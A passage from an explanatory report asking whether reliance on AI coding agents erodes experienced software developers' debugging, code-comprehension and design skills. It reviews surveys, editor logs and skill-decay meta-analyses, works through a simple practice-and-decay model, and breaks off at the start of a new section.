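# Does generative AI erode the skills of experienced software developers, and what would long-term studies need to show?

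## What would it mean for an experienced developer to lose skill to AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code from a request in ordinary language. Software developers now use it for much of their work. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It reported in *AI Coding Agents* (2026) that 90% used AI coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily.

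People keep up a skill largely by using it, so a developer who hands work to AI for years may lose some of the ability to do it alone, which researchers call deskilling. The concern is greatest for experienced developers, because they have the most skill to lose and delegate a great deal of their work. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the senior developers surveyed generated over 80% of their code with agents, a larger share than among juniors.

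### What developers do, and what they hand over

Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order for a partial refund. A developer first designs the change, deciding which part of the system will calculate the refund, where to store the record, and what should happen if the bank never replies. Writing the code requires a lot of reading, because the new code has to fit a program that other people wrote over many years. The developer also writes tests, which are small programs that check the refund code against known answers. A colleague reviews the change before it goes live. If a customer later receives the same refund twice, someone has to debug the code, which means finding the cause and fixing it.

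Developers use two kinds of AI coding tools. Coding assistants suggest or explain code on request. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning work with agents, recounts that early assistants offered autocomplete and conversation, while developers directed the output and fitted it into the program themselves. Coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, do more of the work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, running in a loop, reading and writing files and running commands and tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

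With an assistant, the shop's developer asks for a refund function, reads it, adds it to the code, runs the tests and sees them fail. With an agent, the developer describes the feature in a paragraph, and the agent finds the right files, makes the change, runs the tests and fixes its first mistakes. The agent now does much of the debugging, and the developer may never see it.

The human's remaining work is mostly supervision. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides it into planning the task, waiting while the agent works, reviewing the result, giving the agent new direction, fixing things by hand, and updating the instruction files that guide later runs. Developers can even leave the review to another agent or to automated checks. A developer could therefore take the refund feature from request to release while reading little of the code and debugging none of it.

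### Deskilling and what people mistake for it

Deskilling here means losing a skill because a tool now does the work that kept it up. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, define skills as learned behaviours, supported by relevant knowledge, that people carry out to accomplish a task. They separate skills from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which underlie many skills. As they read the evidence, cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid, threatens skills much more than basic abilities, though they leave open what decades of it might do. So a developer could become worse at debugging without becoming less intelligent.

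Deskilling is easy to confuse with impaired skill formation, which is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. Medical writers have made this distinction most carefully. According to *AI In Dental Education*, a Perspective in *Nature Medicine* reserves "deskilling" for experienced clinicians whose established competence erodes through prolonged reliance on AI. The Perspective uses "never-skilling" for trainees who never build the competence because AI does too much of the reasoning, and "mis-skilling" for learning faulty reasoning from AI errors that nobody questioned.

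An experiment can show skill loss only if its participants had the skill before they started using AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reported on a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which tested how well mostly junior engineers learned a code library that was new to them. The trial is therefore evidence about skill formation, and would have been even if it had recruited senior engineers. An engineer with fifteen years of experience who learns a new programming language with an AI agent may fail to acquire the language while keeping every older skill.

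Codebase knowledge is familiarity with one particular program, not general programming skill. The developer who wrote the shop's refund code by hand remembers why it checks the order number twice, but if an agent wrote it, perhaps nobody does. *Waypoint* warns that giving the agent more autonomy can make the result more correct and still leave the developer with a poorer understanding of the changes. That may hurt the shop badly when refunds go wrong, yet the same developer might debug an unfamiliar program as well as ever. Conversely, a developer who knows one program intimately can fix its faults from memory long after their general debugging has weakened. A test that uses the developer's own codebase therefore can't separate codebase knowledge from general skill.

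"Deskilling" also has an older meaning, which concerns jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that modern management takes skilled work apart. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* gives the three principles he drew from Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management". Managers detach the work process from the workers' skills, separate "conception from execution" so that some people plan the work and others carry it out, and use their hold on the knowledge to control each step. Deskilling in this sense happens to a position, and the person who fills it may be as capable as before but have no occasion to show it.

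Philip Kraft applied the idea to programming in 1977, claiming that managers were trying to simplify and standardise programmers' work until machines could do it. The historians Ensmenger and Aspray reply in *Software as Labor Process* that Kraft mistook managers' hopes for what had happened. Vendors advertised early programming languages as a way to do without programmers, but capable programmers remained scarce for decades. Braverman was more careful than many who cite *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), Braverman thought it too simple to say that capitalism pushes workers in a straight line towards ever more menial labour.

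A job's pay can fall while parts of the work demand more skill. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelance programmers now repair code drafted by AI, and that clients treat this as lighter work and pay less for it, although catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function from scratch. Writers on AI often use "deskilling" for both the devaluing of a job and a person's loss of skill, without separating the two. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, cite Braverman for deskilling as "the erosion of human expertise", which is a claim about people. From here on, "deskilling" means a person's loss of skill.

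### Why finished work cannot reveal the loss

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, each have ten years of experience. Each asks an AI agent for the same refund feature, and the agents produce identical code that goes live on the same day. Ana could have written and repaired this code alone, but Ben has lost that ability over the past four years. Their manager would find no difference between them in delivery dates, bug counts or the code itself.

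Then customers begin to receive double refunds on a day when the agent is unavailable. Ana reads the error logs, suspects that the program resends the payment whenever the bank responds slowly, confirms this and fixes the bug within the hour. Ben tries one change after another and finally waits for the agent to come back. The gap between them already existed on the day of release, but it became visible only when they had to work without the agent.

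Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance, meaning how well someone does a task without AI. It can happen while assisted performance, how well they do the task with AI available, holds steady or rises. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, similarly argues that doctors using an AI system can reach the same clinical decision while doing different amounts of the mental work themselves, and therefore wants to check clinicians' later performance with the AI off. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist who studies programmers, told Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people perform at a high level with these tools because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

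Performance with AI and performance without it can move in opposite directions. In an experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, high-school students practised a new mathematical concept, some of them with an AI tool that would solve the problems outright. Those students did better on the practice questions than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. Because the students were novices, the result is not evidence that experts lose skill.

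A poor score without AI doesn't prove deskilling either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* reports an experiment in which people solved problems with an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost access to it. Their solve rate fell to roughly 20% below that of a group who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped questions twice as often. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes, and the skipping suggests that they became less persistent or were disrupted by the sudden change in working conditions. A test of developers working without AI would have to distinguish such effects from a lasting loss of skill.

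### Three skills to watch

Programming involves several skills. *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*, by Bolici, Crowston and colleagues, starts from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 1976 classification of comprehension, composition (analysing a problem and writing the solution), debugging and modification. It adds skills that professional work demands and teaching tends to neglect, including working with existing codebases, large-scale architecture and many contributors over long periods. Debugging, code comprehension and architectural design matter most here, because a developer who supervises an AI agent still needs all three. Researchers need to define each by something they can observe.

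Debugging is finding and removing the cause of a failure. Researchers can observe this skill by giving a developer an unfamiliar program that fails reproducibly and checking whether they find the fault and fix it without breaking anything else.

Code comprehension is working out what existing code does. To test it, a developer reads unfamiliar code and, without running it, predicts its output for a given input or names the other parts of the program that a proposed change would affect. This is the easiest of the three to score because the answers are right or wrong.

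Architectural design is deciding how to divide a system into parts and how those parts should communicate. The developer receives requirements, such as the number of users, the budget and the failures the system must survive, then proposes a design and defends it against an alternative. No single answer is correct, so experienced judges have to rate the design, and a bad one may cause no problems until someone tries to change the system a year later.

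This list omits composition, the skill agents take over most directly, but losing it might affect the others. Bolici and colleagues note that researchers usually think the ability to interpret code depends on the ability to write it. If so, developers who stop writing code will eventually get worse at reading it, however much reviewing they do. But the same article also cites research in which reading came first and writing built on it, so comprehension could survive a long pause in writing. Much of this research observed students as they learned, which doesn't establish whether skills that develop in a certain order also decay in a linked way decades into a career.

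### Who counts as experienced

Researchers define "experienced" differently, most often by years of work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) requires at least three years of professional work, and its 13 observed participants had between 3 and 25. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of developers in Bangladesh, seniors have four or more years of experience and routinely make architectural decisions. Yu and Moon require six years in industry. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2024) cites earlier estimates that becoming an expert takes two years for one programming language and five for software engineers generally.

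Years of experience are a poor measure of a developer's ability. A 2015 review, *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, concludes that some developers with long careers remain mediocre while some relative novices are very good, and that extra years bring much less benefit once someone is experienced. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) found that among experienced developers, years of experience did not correlate even with their ratings of their own expertise.

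A developer who reaches a three-year experience cut-off in late 2026 started work in 2023, when AI-assisted coding was already spreading, and may never have debugged professionally without it. If that developer does badly in an unaided test, researchers can't tell whether the skill was lost or never formed. The senior developers Yu and Moon interviewed in March 2026 had all entered the industry before generative AI took hold. A study of deskilling needs people like them, and ideally a record of their skills from that time.

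### The causal question

Even a well-documented decline would not by itself incriminate AI. The question to answer is this: how would the same developer perform unaided today had they not used AI? The effect of AI use is a difference between two scores:

effect = unaided score today, after using AI − unaided score today, had the developer not used AI

Suppose a developer scored 70 out of 100 on a debugging test in 2023 and scores 66 in 2026. If they would have stayed at 70 without AI, the tools lowered their score by four points. If they moved into a role full of meetings and would have slipped to 66 anyway, the tools had no effect. Now suppose the score rose to 73 but would have reached 78 without AI. The tools lowered it by five points, but the developer has lost nothing they had in 2023, so strictly this is impaired skill formation rather than skill loss. We can therefore compare a developer's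 score with their earlier score or with the score they would have had without AI. The two comparisons should usually give similar results for people with long careers, whose ability has mostly levelled off, but could give very different results for people three years in.

A developer's skills should be compared with what they would have been had the same developer spent the same months in the same job, doing by hand what the agent did. Comparing them with the skills of someone who gave up programming would make AI look harmless, because that person's skills would fade too. AI could also improve some skills while weakening others. If an agent takes over routine code, for example, a developer might have more time for architecture and get better at design but worse at debugging.

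Researchers can measure only the first of the two scores for any one developer. They have to estimate the other, either from similar people who did not use AI or from the developer's own earlier record. Similar people who don't use AI are becoming hard to find, because 90% of professionals already use agents every week.

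## Which parts of their work do experienced developers now practise less?

A skill can erode from disuse only if developers practise it less than they used to. They have clearly handed much of their code writing to AI. The evidence on whether they also do less debugging, code reading and design is thinner, and some of it conflicts.

### Writing code

In JetBrains' mid-2026 survey, professional developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their previous month's code outright, and that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from wide bands and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Over half of the developers said they wrote less than a fifth of their code by hand.

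The share of code written by AI has risen quickly. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, surveys developers at more than 500 organisations. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) puts the average share of AI-authored code at 24% in the last quarter of 2025, 34% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52% in the second. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In a survey of European IT professionals, 45% wrote half or less of their code themselves and 16% wrote less than a tenth (Salivio, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, 2026).

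Developers can write a smaller share of their code by hand without writing fewer lines by hand. Someone who used to write 1,000 lines a month and now ships 2,000, half of them from an agent, still writes 1,000. The DX figures are consistent with this. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), the median pull request, a proposed change submitted for review, grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. If AI wrote 24% of the 44 lines and 52% of the 72, people wrote about 33 lines of the first and 35 of the second. This arithmetic is rough, because the 24% dates from a few months after the 44 lines, and DX treats its survey answers as estimates of how much work people delegate, not as counts of lines. DX's newsletter also gives a lower figure for AI's share in early 2026, 27.4%.

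Even so, many developers probably write less code without AI than they used to. One in five of the JetBrains respondents wrote none, however much code they produced in total. There is also some logged evidence about experienced developers. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis of open-source projects by Xu and colleagues, which found that core developers' output of original code dropped by 19% after the assistant GitHub Copilot arrived.

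Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who already used AI assistants, with 158 eligible respondents in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025. Of these, 95 people answered both surveys. About half were mid-career and 37% were senior. The engineers rated how using an assistant changed the time they spent on each of six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. Writing code had by far the lowest score. In the second survey it averaged 1.93, with 82% reporting that they spent less time on it and 2% reporting more.

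Developers also tend to use AI to generate code in areas they already know. This was the most common use of AI in development, at 67%, in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Experienced developers who do this get less practice at something they already do well.

### Debugging and design

The engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study reported almost no change in the time they spent on debugging or design. Among the 88 who rated every task in both waves, the average rating for debugging was 2.84 both times, and the average for design went from 2.94 to 2.89, all just under the neutral 3. But these engineers mostly used chatbots and autocomplete, so they could not have delegated a whole debugging session as easily as developers can now.

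*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), a newer survey, asked more specific questions. Between June and September 2026, programmers rated how far they agreed with 26 statements, such as "I find and fix bugs in code", on a five-point scale. They rated each statement once for programming with AI and once for programming without it, and the study compared the two ratings. The analysis covered 48 people, of whom 33 were software engineers, 9 were students and 6 were researchers or educators.

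One of the largest drops was in the use of a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that the developer can go through it line by line and watch the values change. Agreement with "I use a debugger to step through code line by line" fell by 1.23 points, from 3.92 without AI to 2.69 with it. Yet the rating for finding and fixing bugs fell by only 0.10, and a statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than half a point, the threshold the researchers had set for a practical change.

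People can probably fix as many bugs while using the debugger so much less because they now fix them another way. One of Vella and Blincoe's engineers described pasting the error message into ChatGPT and getting back a list of possible causes. In the Stack Overflow survey, 61% of developers using AI for development used it for debugging. Someone who does this can truthfully agree that they find and fix bugs, even though the AI found them. The debugger result is therefore better evidence about practice, because it describes something developers do themselves. It is still incomplete, since many programmers debug by reading error logs or printing out values and rarely open a debugger.

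Developers still do some debugging mostly without AI. Only 20% of the Stack Overflow respondents used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers use. The shop's developers may still hunt for the cause of the double refunds themselves, even if agents now fix most bugs before release.

The evidence on design is harder to interpret. Mali and colleagues found that agreement with "I have control over the code design and architecture" fell from 4.54 to 3.38, a difference of −1.17, and 30 of the 48 respondents gave it a lower rating with AI. But a developer can practise design and still feel less control over it, for example by spending an afternoon working out with an agent how to structure a refund service. Respondents also reported breaking large problems into smaller parts less often (−0.56). That skill is close to the core of design, so the decline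 counts against the hope that agents free developers to spend their time on architecture. Vella and Blincoe's interviews by questionnaire also count against it, because some engineers said they were doing more "higher-level thinking" but mostly described directing the assistant and checking its output.

The differences were larger for more experienced people. Averaged over all 26 statements, ratings were 0.64 points lower with AI among the 34 people with at least five years of programming, and 0.10 lower among the 14 with less. This is weak evidence that experienced developers have lost the most practice. The average includes feelings, such as deep focus, as well as activities. The researchers chose the five-year line after collecting the data, and no single statement showed a reliable gap between the two groups. Experienced people also gave higher ratings to programming without AI, which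 may reflect better skills or fonder memories.

### Why reported time is a weak measure of practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people's own estimates, and developers are poor judges of how AI affects their time. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

Logs can also give a different picture from survey answers. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from the code editors of 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of them had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The number of characters the AI users typed per month rose by an average of 587 each month, against 75 for the others. In a separate survey of 62 professionals, however, 56.5% said that AI had reduced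 the time they spent coding. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and someone can type more in less time. But they show that it would be unsafe to infer from a developer's report of spending less time coding that their hands-on work has shrunk.

In the same logs, AI users started the debugger about as often at the end of the two years as at the beginning, while the comparison group's use fell slightly. If assistants had been replacing debugging by then, the AI users' count should have dropped. However, the records stop before agents took over much of the work, and the comparison group may have been using ChatGPT or another company's assistant.

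Vella and Blincoe asked engineers to compare working with AI to working without it, so the survey could miss changes in how they spent their time between waves. An engineer who answered "less" both times may have halved their coding hours in between. And because 81% had already reported spending less time writing code in the first wave, few ratings could fall much further.

Even an accurate record of hours wouldn't show which skills a developer practised. Suppose Ben spends an hour on a bug in 2022 and an hour on a similar one in 2026. In 2022 he forms a theory about the cause, tests it, finds it wrong and tries again. In 2026 he sends an agent three requests and reads its replies. A time sheet would show an hour of debugging in both years, but only the first hour exercised the skill he would need if the agent were unavailable. Mali and colleagues' data have a similar problem. Ratings for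 writing large blocks of original code from scratch were slightly higher with AI (+0.08), which makes little sense unless some respondents counted code that the AI had written for them.

### Reading code, and whether review counts as practice

Developers appear to read less of what other people write, but somebody has to read what the AI produces. Mali and colleagues found lower ratings with AI for reviewing colleagues' pull requests (−0.67), with 18 people giving a lower rating and nobody a higher one, and for reading documentation to solve a problem (−0.94). However, Xu and colleagues found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived, and the pull requests that DX measured are much longer than they were a year ago.

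Vella and Blincoe summarised the overall shift with a balance score. They averaged each engineer's ratings for three checking tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging) and subtracted the average for three creating tasks (designing, writing and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does). The balance moved from 0.26 to 0.53 in favour of checking, which was statistically significant, although no single task changed significantly. The checking average in the second wave was 2.92, still just below neutral, so on average engineers did not report checking more than they would without AI. The balance moved towards checking because ratings for creating had fallen further.

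The researchers suspect that these categories miss a lot of code reading. An engineer who glances over a suggested function and rejects it has read and judged code, but may not think of that as "code review" when filling in a questionnaire. The researchers propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

Reviewing AI code may itself be practice. To review the agent's refund function properly, Ana has to work out what it will do when the bank replies late, without having written it and perhaps without running it. The previous section proposed testing code comprehension in almost exactly this way. Since agents produce so much code, she might now get more of this practice than when she wrote everything herself. Vella and Blincoe add that supervising an AI assistant is active work, unlike the passive watching that earlier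 automation researchers blamed for operators' slowness in taking over. An engineer has to judge each piece of generated code afresh, whereas an industrial operator can compare a gauge with a target value.

The argument depends on how closely developers read the code. In the survey Salivio reports, 59% of respondents said that they always verify what AI produces, but a developer can verify code by running the tests without reading it. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and the easiest way is often to see whether the program works. Mali and colleagues' respondents said that they lost track of what a piece of code was supposed to do more often with AI than without (a difference of 0.88), which suggests that they weren't reading it carefully. Some companies are also automating part of code review. DX describes how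 Dropbox uses agents to check changes and give human reviewers a risk rating.

Review is also better practice for some skills than for others. A developer reviewing an agent's bug fix already has a proposed cause to accept or reject, but the hard part of debugging is usually finding the cause among many candidates. Design similarly requires weighing one structure against another, and Mali and colleagues note that AI models often offer a single solution by default, which hides the alternatives. Careful review could therefore plausibly maintain a developer's comprehension while doing much less for debugging and design. None of these studies tested developers' skills without AI, so none can settle this.

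The table sets out how practice seems to have changed for each of the three skills, and how much confidence the evidence allows.

| Skill | How practice has changed | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Developers step through code themselves much less, according to Mali and colleagues, but report fixing about as many bugs. AI probably does more of the search for causes. | Fairly sure that the method has changed. Unsure how much searching developers still do, because the logs from Sergeyuk and colleagues end in 2024 and show no fall among AI users. |
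| Code comprehension | Developers probably read less of their colleagues' code and documentation, and more code written by AI. | Unsure whether practice has risen or fallen overall. It depends on how closely people read AI code, which none of these surveys measured. |
| Architectural design | Vella and Blincoe found little change in reported time. Mali and colleagues found less control over design and less breaking down of problems. | A fall is plausible but uncertain. The evidence is one small survey, and feeling less in control is only an indirect sign of less practice. |

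## How does disuse wear down a skill, and does experience protect against it?

Practising a skill less does little harm if the skill barely fades. Psychologists have studied how fast skills fade since the early twentieth century, usually by training people on a task, testing them, and testing them again after days or months without practice. The drop between the two tests measures skill decay, the decline of a learned skill during a period of little or no practice.

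### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. It combined 178 results from about fifty articles, in a literature whose tasks range from typing to instrument flying. To compare such different tasks, it used the standardised effect, d, which here is the score after a gap in practice minus the score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). The average d was −0.95, which means that after the gap, the typical person scored lower than about five in six people had at the end of training.

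Longer gaps tended to bring larger losses, but unevenly. People tested after one to seven days had lost about one standard deviation, while those tested after one to three months had lost only 0.65. For gaps of more than a year, the article's summary gives a loss of 1.4, but its detailed figures give 1.27, based on only three results. About half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and 88% came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from research closer to workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between gap length and loss.

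*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, surgical technique and shooting. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after roughly 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after roughly 13 months. The dissertation behind the article, Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), estimates that after nine to twelve months of infrequent use, someone who had finished training in the middle of the group for accuracy would perform at the 16th percentile of that group, and someone at the 90th percentile would drop to the 61st.

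These figures can't be applied directly to software developers. The experiments mostly measured how much people retained of something they had just learned, whereas a developer with ten years of experience has practised for thousands of hours. Tatel and Ackerman also left out purely mental tasks, and debugging and design are largely mental. They gathered many more long gaps than earlier reviewers had, but nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's main analyses lasted a week or less.

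### Which skills fade fastest

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In Arthur and colleagues' data, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and 0.75 for physical tasks. They excluded any study in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, because they counted this as practice. An earlier meta-analysis they cite found that mental rehearsal helps people retain cognitive tasks more than physical ones, so a developer who works out a problem's likely cause before reading the agent's answer may be getting some of that benefit.

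Psychologists also distinguish step-by-step tasks, such as a preflight check, from continuous ones, such as keeping a moving target in view. Older studies found that people forget fixed sequences sooner. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with a loss of 0.71 for step-by-step tasks and 1.04 for continuous ones. They suspected an artefact, because they had classed problem solving as continuous, which put most of their cognitive tasks in that group and may have inflated its average loss. Tatel found no consistent difference and pointed out that many real jobs, such as surgery, mix the two. Debugging also mixes them, since reproducing a failure and setting up the debugger follow a routine, but the search for a cause has no fixed order. The distinction therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast debugging skill as a whole would fade.

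Tatel's results on realistic tasks are more encouraging. Accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks, such as tapping keys or tracking a dot, but by only about 0.05 on real-world ones. People also tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Since the real-world tasks were also more complex, Tatel couldn't tell whether realism or complexity protected them. Programming is both realistic and complex, so on this evidence it should fade relatively slowly, though the fact that it is mental work suggests faster decay. Nobody has pooled enough studies of complex mental work to settle which matters more.

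### What long experience changes

Experience protects a skill partly through overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after first doing it correctly. If a recruit needs ten attempts to assemble a weapon without error, five further attempts are 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers considered it the most important influence on retention, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues found almost none, but only 30 of their results included any information about overlearning, and the amounts varied little. An experienced developer who has fixed several thousand bugs has overlearned far more than anyone in these experiments, so any estimate of how much this protects their skills is an extrapolation.

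Bahrick (1979), as described by Arthur and colleagues, compared people who performed equally well at the end of training. Those with earlier training in the material retained more of it later, which fits the idea that past practice has a lasting effect. Two developers with identical scores today could therefore lose skill at different speeds, and a single test would not be enough to tell who was at greater risk.

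Experience is also uneven. Greengrass notes that a doctor with long general experience may have only a weak mental picture of a particular illness. Similarly, Ana may have debugged hundreds of payment failures but only two memory leaks, so her years in the job would protect her much less when a memory leak appears.

Even when a skill has faded, people usually regain it quickly. The earliest studies found that after a long gap, people needed far fewer attempts to regain their old level than they had needed to reach it the first time. Tatel compares this to an adult who wobbles on a bicycle after years away and soon rides smoothly. Ben, who could no longer fix the double refunds, might recover most of what he had lost after a few weeks of debugging by hand. That would be too late for the shop's customers that day, just as relearning chest compressions quickly doesn't help a patient who needed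 good ones in the first minute.

Fast relearning also makes decay easy to miss. Researchers often report one score for a whole session, which includes later attempts, when people have already improved. Of the 1,352 results in Tatel's dissertation, 378 showed people doing better after the gap than before it, and 256 of those came from gaps of a week or less. Some participants were in effect still learning. The published rates therefore probably understate the loss on a person's first unaided attempt, which is often the one that matters in an emergency.

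### Losing a skill while still doing the job

In most of these experiments people stopped doing the task. Developers who use agents continue to ship features and fix bugs, and the psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) that continuing to do the task can make the loss of skill harder to notice. They start from the finding that cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. They add that people can stop using part of a skill while continuing with the task, as airline pilots do when the autopilot flies. Conventional automation follows fixed rules, but an AI assistant recognises patterns, weighs outcomes and suggests what to do, work that experts used to do themselves. They conclude that regular use of AI should erode expert skill more than older automation did.

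People who stop doing a task know they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates successfully with AI help every week has no such warning, because the surgeon is still operating and the outcomes are still good. Similarly, Ben's refund features work and he has been debugging with AI help all year, so nothing in his daily work would make him doubt that he could debug alone.

The argument is plausible, but Macnamara and colleagues offer no data of their own, and they concede that the loss may not matter where AI becomes nearly perfect. Whether AI would "accelerate" the loss, as they put it, also depends on the comparison. A developer who supervises an agent is still practising something, so their skill should fade faster than that of a colleague working by hand but more slowly than that of someone who has left programming. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what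 remains?*, call the same mechanism "substitution of practice" and treat it as a hypothesis, because the studies they reviewed mostly followed individuals for minutes to weeks.

### How fast programmers forget code

Some direct evidence exists on how programmers forget, but it concerns codebase knowledge, not general skill. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, asked developers on ten open-source projects to pick a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rate how well they knew its contents from 1 to 9. They then checked the project's records to see when and how often each person had changed the file. They kept 60 responses and compared them with the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

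share remembered = e^(−t/s)

Here t is the number of days since the person last worked on the material and s is the strength of the memory. A larger s means slower forgetting. For the 27 developers who had changed their file on only one day, the median s was 65, so a typical developer in this group lost half their familiarity with the file after about 45 days. At that rate, a developer loses about 37% of what they know about a file each month.

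Developers tended to feel they knew a file better if they had edited it on more separate days (a strong rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match). One developer who had edited a file on 11 days still rated their familiarity at 8 out of 9 after 299 days. Familiarity also correlated with the share of the file a developer had written (0.55), but hardly at all with how closely they followed other people's changes to it (0.04).

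That last result may be relevant to agents, because a developer whose agent edits the refund code is also following changes they didn't write. If following changes adds so little familiarity, approving an agent's edits might add little too. But Krüger and colleagues suspected that some respondents counted reading a notification as "tracking", and close review could add much more familiarity. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested whether they could explain or repair the code.

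### A model of practice and decay

A simple equation shows how these influences fit together:

skill next month = (1 − δ) × skill this month + g × practice this month

Let a developer's skill before AI be 1, where 0 is the level of someone who has never practised, and let their monthly amount of practice before AI also be 1. Each month, a share δ (delta) of their skill fades, and practising as much as they did before AI adds g. If their skill was steady before AI, practice must have replaced exactly what faded, so g equals δ.

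Now assume that δ is 2% and that AI cuts practice to 30% of its old level. After one month, skill is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.986. Repeating the step gives a general formula:

skill after t months = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.98^t

Skill falls to about 0.92 after six months, 0.73 after two years and 0.51 after five. It approaches 0.30, where the monthly gain (0.006) equals the monthly loss (2% of 0.30). If gains are proportional to practice, a developer who keeps 30% of the practice eventually keeps 30% of the skill. The loss is still small after six months, so even under these pessimistic assumptions a developer would have little reason for alarm by then.

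The equation's results depend on the assumed values, and nobody has measured δ for experienced developers. With no practice at all, a δ of 2% halves a skill in 34 months. Tatel and Ackerman's half-lives of 6.5 to 13 months for newly trained skills imply a δ of roughly 5% to 10%. With a δ of 6%, the developer in the example would be down to 0.46 after two years. Overlearning should make an expert's rate much lower, but how much lower is unknown. DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a report by Australia's defence research agency, warns that a model's output depends greatly on how it represents learning and forgetting. The equation is useful for working out what different assumptions imply, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

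The model's weakest assumption for experts is that all practice is equally useful. A junior developer may learn something from almost every bug, but the tenth missing-value error of the month teaches Ana almost nothing that the first two didn't. She could therefore lose much of her practice and still get most of the benefit. Suppose 30% of her old practice still yields 80% of the old monthly gain. The gain then drops from 0.020 to 0.016, rather than to 0.006 as in the first version. Her skill is 0.92 after two years and levels off at 0.80.

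Experience could also protect Ana by slowing the fading. Suppose her returns to practice don't diminish, but overlearning has cut δ to 0.5% a month. Her skill is again 0.92 after two years, but this time it is still falling very slowly toward 0.30.

| Time since practice fell to 30% | Skill fades 2% a month, gains proportional to practice | Skill fades 2% a month, but 30% of practice gives 80% of the gain | Skill fades 0.5% a month, gains proportional to practice |
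|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 24 months | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 60 months | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Eventually | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

In both expert versions, the loss after two years is less than a third of the loss in the first version. Researchers who tested Ana at two years could not tell which of these two versions described her, although one implies a modest permanent loss and the other a severe one. This affects how far apart a longitudinal study should space its tests.

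Diminishing returns protect someone who practises less, but not someone who stops. Without practice there are no gains to offset the decay, so at a δ of 2% skill falls to 0.62 after two years, however experienced the person is. This matters for developers who now write no code by hand. Experienced developers who still do a moderate amount of work unaided should be the safest. Tatel found that even occasionally performing a task slowed the loss of accuracy, although not of speed.

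### Debugging, comprehension and design

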